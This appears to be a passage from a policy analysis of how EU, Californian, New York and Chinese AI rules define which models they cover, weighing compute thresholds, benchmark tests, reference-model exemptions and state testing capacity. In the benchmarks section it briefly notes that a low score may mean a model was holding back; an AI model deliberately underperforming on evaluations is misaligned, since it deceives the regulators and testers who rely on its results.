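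The EU code uses forecasts as warnings, but they don't determine which models it covers. Providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, which seems about as precise as the method allows.

### Comparison with models already tested

If a thorough assessment has found one model acceptable, a weaker model of the same kind probably needs less work. The EU code builds on this idea with what it calls "similarly safe or safer" models. The provider compares its model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk, and must meet three conditions:

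- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

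Suppose a company has fully assessed a model that scores 74 on general ability, 40 on biology and 50 on hacking. Its new, cheaper model scores 70, 45 and 46. The new model could count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but probably not for biological weapons, because its biology score is 5 points higher.

The provider of a similarly safe model doesn't need to have independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk, give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release, or publish a summary of its report. It must still run its own evaluations. This is a sensible saving for a company that releases many small versions of a large model.

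The reference model is the weak point. It must either have undergone the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without that assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This brings back part of the circularity, because a model may have no known problems only because nobody looked hard for them.

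Small increases could also add up. If each new model is 2 points above the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the fifth new model is 10 points above the original. The text doesn't expressly require a comparison with the original, although the provider would have to judge each increase harmless and each model would have to complete the assessment before serving as a reference.

A provider can rarely use a competitor's closed model as its reference, because it needs detailed knowledge of the model, including access to its parameters. If a model loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

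The code's security commitment uses a different comparison, exempting any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is presumably that a thief would have little to gain. The best open models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a closed model might not need this protection for very long.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

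A law could also presume that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Developers would then no longer benefit from skipping tests, because they would need the results to rebut the presumption. The EU does this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must supply the evidence against the presumption.

A developer can show that a model has an ability far more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, so Heim and Koessler expect many false negatives. For example, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts in a test. A criminal who used the tester's methods and made 1,000 attempts with that model could expect about ten successes, and one with better methods could expect more.

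If the presumption applied to every model, it would be as expensive as testing them all, which is 20,000 units in the invented example. It is affordable in the EU because it applies only to models already selected by compute. This makes the compute filter harder to escape, but it doesn't catch dangerous models that the filter missed.

### Testing and alerts by the state

The state can also test models itself. Stan reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models since August 2026. State testing addresses the incentive problem better than any other option because the tester gains nothing from a low score.

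The obvious limit on testing is staff capacity. Suppose the 36 people whom Stan counts in the EU's evaluation unit work in twelve teams of three, and each team takes 20 working days to test one model for one risk. The code names four risks that providers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing 200 models for all four would take about six years, even if the unit did nothing else. Testing the 30 that the filter flagged would take about eleven months.

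The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter have called for a safety unit of 100 people. That would cut the six years to a little over two. The Commission can't easily borrow the extra staff, because specialist evaluators of frontier AI are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred working full-time across all organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no regulation to enforce.

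State testing therefore works better for selected models. In the EU, the scientific panel can select them through its alerts, for example if it notices that a small model does surprisingly well on a public hacking benchmark. The panel is less likely to notice a model that nobody outside the company has used, so its alerts will often come after release. An employee who knows about a worrying result might report it sooner, and the code's drafters also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office.

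### "No more than a year behind"

Some definitions depend on how a model compares with its competitors, not on whether it is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across many general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

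Suppose the best model widely deployed a year ago scores 70 and today's best scores 85. Under the Forum's definition, a new model that scores 72 is at the frontier and one that scores 68 is not. A year later the threshold rises from 70 to 85, and the model that scored 72 is no longer at the frontier, even though it hasn't changed.

The circularity is weaker for general benchmarks because developers already run them to advertise the results, and a company can't easily tell customers that a model scores 80 and tell a regulator that it scores 65. Developers don't have the same commercial reason to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with nerve agents, because they wouldn't advertise a high score.

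A relative definition also follows the frontier without anyone amending it, but the number of models it covers depends on the pace of progress. Hardly any model would qualify if the best score had risen only from 84 to 85 over the year, but a great many would if it had risen from 50 to 85. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their definition leaves out models with a narrow dangerous skill and poor general scores.

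A more serious problem is that a dangerous model is still dangerous after a year. Hacker and colleagues make the same objection to the EU's reference to the "most advanced" models. A relative test is reasonable for choosing which companies to audit first, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues want it for, but it is a poor way to decide when to stop monitoring a model that can help someone build a weapon.

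A compute threshold can also be relative. Heim and Koessler mention one set automatically at a tenth of the largest training run. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. Applying it would require no model testing, but the leading laboratories don't publish their compute, so smaller developers would need a regulator to tell them the figure.

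### Are benchmarks good enough to be legal triggers?

Benchmarks have an advantage over compute because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, outsiders may be able to check a result by repeating the test, whereas they can check compute only by monitoring the hardware. But people would first have to agree on which tests to trust, and they haven't yet.

A model just below a capability threshold can reach it by chance. If the legal threshold is 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that would answer 57% of all such questions correctly has about a one in five chance of reaching it. With 2,000 questions, the chance falls below 1%. A law would therefore have to fix the length of the test, the number of attempts, the tools and the settings, none of which a compute threshold requires.

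Fairness and secrecy also conflict. Companies should be able to read a legal test in advance, but published questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. A regulator could publish sample questions and keep the real ones private, but a developer could then only estimate its own result.

These weaknesses make low scores less reliable than high ones. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, but also that it refused, that it was holding back or that the tester was careless. A high score is harder to explain away, and a developer whose model had already seen the answers could show this with new questions. Benchmarks therefore seem good enough to bring a model under closer scrutiny, but not to exempt it on their own. The EU code's rule on similar models is riskier, because it uses low scores to excuse providers from outside evaluation.

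## Who can change the thresholds, and will they?

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation, but only the state legislatures can change California's and New York's. None of the three thresholds had changed by early December 2026. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Anthropic wants the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP lowered to 10^25 for large developers.

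### Why a fixed number covers more models

The number of models above a fixed threshold can only rise, and it tends to rise faster each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, helps explain why.

Kumar and Manning looked at how developers divide training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used 8.6%. The larger models used about ten times as much compute in total, but each one also used about ten times as much, so there were roughly the same number of models in both groups.

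Suppose each band gains 15 models a year. When the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, one band is above the EU threshold and 15 new models cross it each year. At 10^27 FLOP, two bands are above the threshold and 30 models cross it. At 10^28 FLOP, three bands are above it and 45 models cross it, even though each band still gains 15 a year.

The forecast assumes that the world's AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

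| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast for 10^25 is holding up fairly well. Epoch AI had counted 33 models by mid-2025. If developers have added two a month since then and keep to that pace, the total will be about 117 at the end of 2028, which is within the forecast's range but well below its median. The pace may be picking up. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months.

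The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. Published estimates put only three models above that threshold, though a few current flagships with undisclosed training compute might also exceed it. Reaching even the low end of the forecast range would take about 40 more models above the threshold in the next 25 months.

Lack of money is not holding developers back. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. But this money also pays for experiments and running models for customers, so total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

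### What Anthropic disclosed in December

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

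Based on Anthropic's spending, its flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, had seemed very likely to be above 10^26 operations, but that is now less certain. However, "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still be above the threshold. Anthropic's decision to publish a framework under SB 53 also implies that it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model that large.

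The disclosure matters a good deal for SB 53 because the law's main duties cover only frontier models. California apparently did not require Anthropic to publish a release report or a summary of catastrophic risks for most of its 2026 models.

McCandlish similarly said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. He also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, although OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

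McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company asking for a rule against its own interest is more credible than most lobbyists. Still, the extra burden would be modest for a developer that already has a safety framework.

### The dispute over the EU threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary". Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty to keep the threshold up to date. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, so it would be difficult to compel it to act.

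The Article 97 procedure is quick by EU standards. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the change but can't rewrite it.

The article gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but doesn't specify whether it should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models of ordinary capability cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

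Most of the early pressure was to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. Providers can already contest it under Article 52, so the experts presumably wanted something clearer or easier to use. The Joint Research Centre's study also favoured a higher threshold.

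The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules, and the resulting 2026 Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. The Commission's consolidated text marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51 has no such marks.

In February 2026 the Commission ranked its planned secondary legislation in an internal note, which LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises. The top priority was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The review of the compute threshold was also a priority, but the Commission moved the criteria for systemic risk to a less urgent list. This is awkward because, if the threshold goes up, the Commission will have to rely more on those criteria to designate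 the models that drop below it.

By April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, which Bertuzzi described as based on the technology of 2023. It apparently hadn't done so by late November either. The Act's advisory forum met on 16 November, and the AI Board, where the member states coordinate on the Act, met two days later. Both heard updates on recent technical developments, but Uuk's summaries of the meetings mention no decision on the threshold. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

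The Commission doesn't need to wait for the Board, and it has a reason to decide soon. The grace period for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, ends on 2 August 2027. To spare their providers the stricter duties, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act by about the start of May 2027, or by February if Parliament or the Council took the full six months to review it.

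### What raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would do

An EU threshold of 10^26 would match those of California and New York and would remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities from most models that now have it. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimated training compute above 10^26.

| Kind of model | Example | Effect of the higher threshold | Could the Commission designate it? |
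|---|---|---|---|
| Largest American models | Grok 4 | Keeps the presumption | No need |
| Efficient models at the frontier | Many of the 2026 Claude models | Loses it | Yes, on capability |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models | Kimi K3 | Loses it | Perhaps |
| European models behind the frontier | Mistral Large 2 | Loses it | Very unlikely |
| Former frontier models | GPT-4 | Loses it | Very unlikely |

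The last two rows are the best argument for the change. Mistral would be free of duties designed for the world's most advanced models, which is roughly what France and Germany want. OpenAI would not have to keep evaluating a model now outperformed by much smaller ones. All of these companies would still have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

The problem is in the second row. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that matches the best in the world. The model's capabilities would still put it in the stricter class, and Article 52 would require the laboratory to notify the Commission. But in its current guidelines, the Commission expects a notification only when a model crosses a compute threshold, so the laboratory might not send one. If the laboratory disagreed about the model's capabilities, the Commission would have to argue that the model belongs in the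 stricter class, whereas today the laboratory has to argue that it doesn't.

Kimi K3 is a harder case because open-weight models lag the best closed ones, so Moonshot could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced. The Commission could point instead to the model's autonomy, its use of tools or its number of users. Even if the Commission won, its decision might come months after people had downloaded the weights.

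Designation also takes staff, because the Commission's small evaluation unit would have to gather evidence on each model, hear the provider and perhaps defend the decision in court. The presumption takes almost no work. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore save work for the providers of old models but create work for the Commission on the models it should worry about most. Raising it looked like a better idea in 2025, when it was reasonable to assume that the leading models would soon all be above 10^26.

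A relative threshold is a possible compromise. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exempt GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 and probably Kimi K3. It could still miss very efficient frontier models, but fewer than a threshold of 10^26 would.

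### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the review mainly as a way to keep the law from covering too many models, since more could cross the threshold as computing improves. Anthropic's disclosure gives the department at least as much reason to worry about models below the threshold.

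The first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to be out yet. Its entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing date.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider several factors, including whether developers can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will cover them, how simple the test is to apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. A compute threshold gives developers advance notice and is simple to apply, but it is hard for others to verify because only the developer knows how much compute was used. A capability test would be easier to verify, but it would come later and be more complicated.

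None of these factors favours 10^26 over 10^25, because the two thresholds are equally simple and equally hard to verify. The department must also make sure that the definitions reflect technological developments and "widely accepted national and international standards". Both requirements seem to favour 10^25, given what Anthropic has disclosed and that the EU already uses that threshold.

The department may not review this evidence, however. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would review only public input submitted through its online form before 1 June 2026. Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25, the Hugging Face breach and McCandlish's disclosure all came later. The department can presumably still consider them on its own initiative.

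If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and kept the revenue test, companies that already have the heavier duties would have to apply them to more models, such as GPT-5 and many of the 2026 Claude models. Few other companies would become subject to the heavier duties, because a developer would still need more than $500 million of revenue. Smaller developers with models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would become subject to the lighter duties, unless the legislature limited the change to large developers, as Anthropic recommends.

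A separate set of proposals could change the law far more. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger oversight, and their report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations, including baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

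The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would make the compute threshold irrelevant to those standards and cover thousands of small firms. The legislature would more likely have to write a new scope trigger, which the announcement's recommendations don't include.

Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, and that a bill that takes effect sooner generally needs a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in 2027 to change the thresholds would therefore normally apply from January 2028. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

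### New York and China

New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, but it almost certainly can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The statute sets them, and an agency's rules can fill gaps in a statute but not contradict it.

The office could still affect which models are covered by deciding what counts toward the thresholds. For example, it could rule that generating private training data is part of the training run, which would bring in some models now just below the threshold. It could also specify how large a stake makes an investor an affiliate.

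For anything more, New York needs a new act, which it can pass quickly when the governor and legislature agree. It replaced the entire first RAISE Act about three months after Hochul signed it. New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds, but neither would automatically follow a change in California. If California adopted a threshold of 10^25, theirs would no longer match unless they amended their own laws.

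Chinese regulators have the most freedom to change their thresholds. The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries issued the Interim Measures themselves, three months after publishing a draft, and could amend them the same way. They could also interpret the public-opinion test more broadly without amending it. When they became concerned about AI companions, they issued separate measures with different user thresholds.

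They could add a compute threshold by the same route, and the draft export catalogue shows that Chinese ministries are willing to write 10^26 operations into a rule. Changing a technical standard would have a narrower effect. It could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to the existing assessment, but a laboratory that offers no public service would still be exempt.

### How federal law could displace the state tests

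Congress could override all three state laws, because a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law. The Trump administration can't do this by itself. Moses reports that the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. The task force would have to persuade a court to strike them down.

A federal law might not change which models are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American bills often use a high compute threshold. The July 2026 text of Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for example, uses California's method of counting compute.

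A federal law's wording on state law could matter more than its threshold. Suppose California lowers its threshold to 10^25 operations in 2027, and Congress then passes a law for models trained with more than 10^26. If the federal law only sets a minimum, the developer of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations keeps its Californian duties. If the federal law bars states from regulating frontier AI at all, the developer has no duties for that model under either law, and would have to evaluate it only if it also offered the model in Europe.
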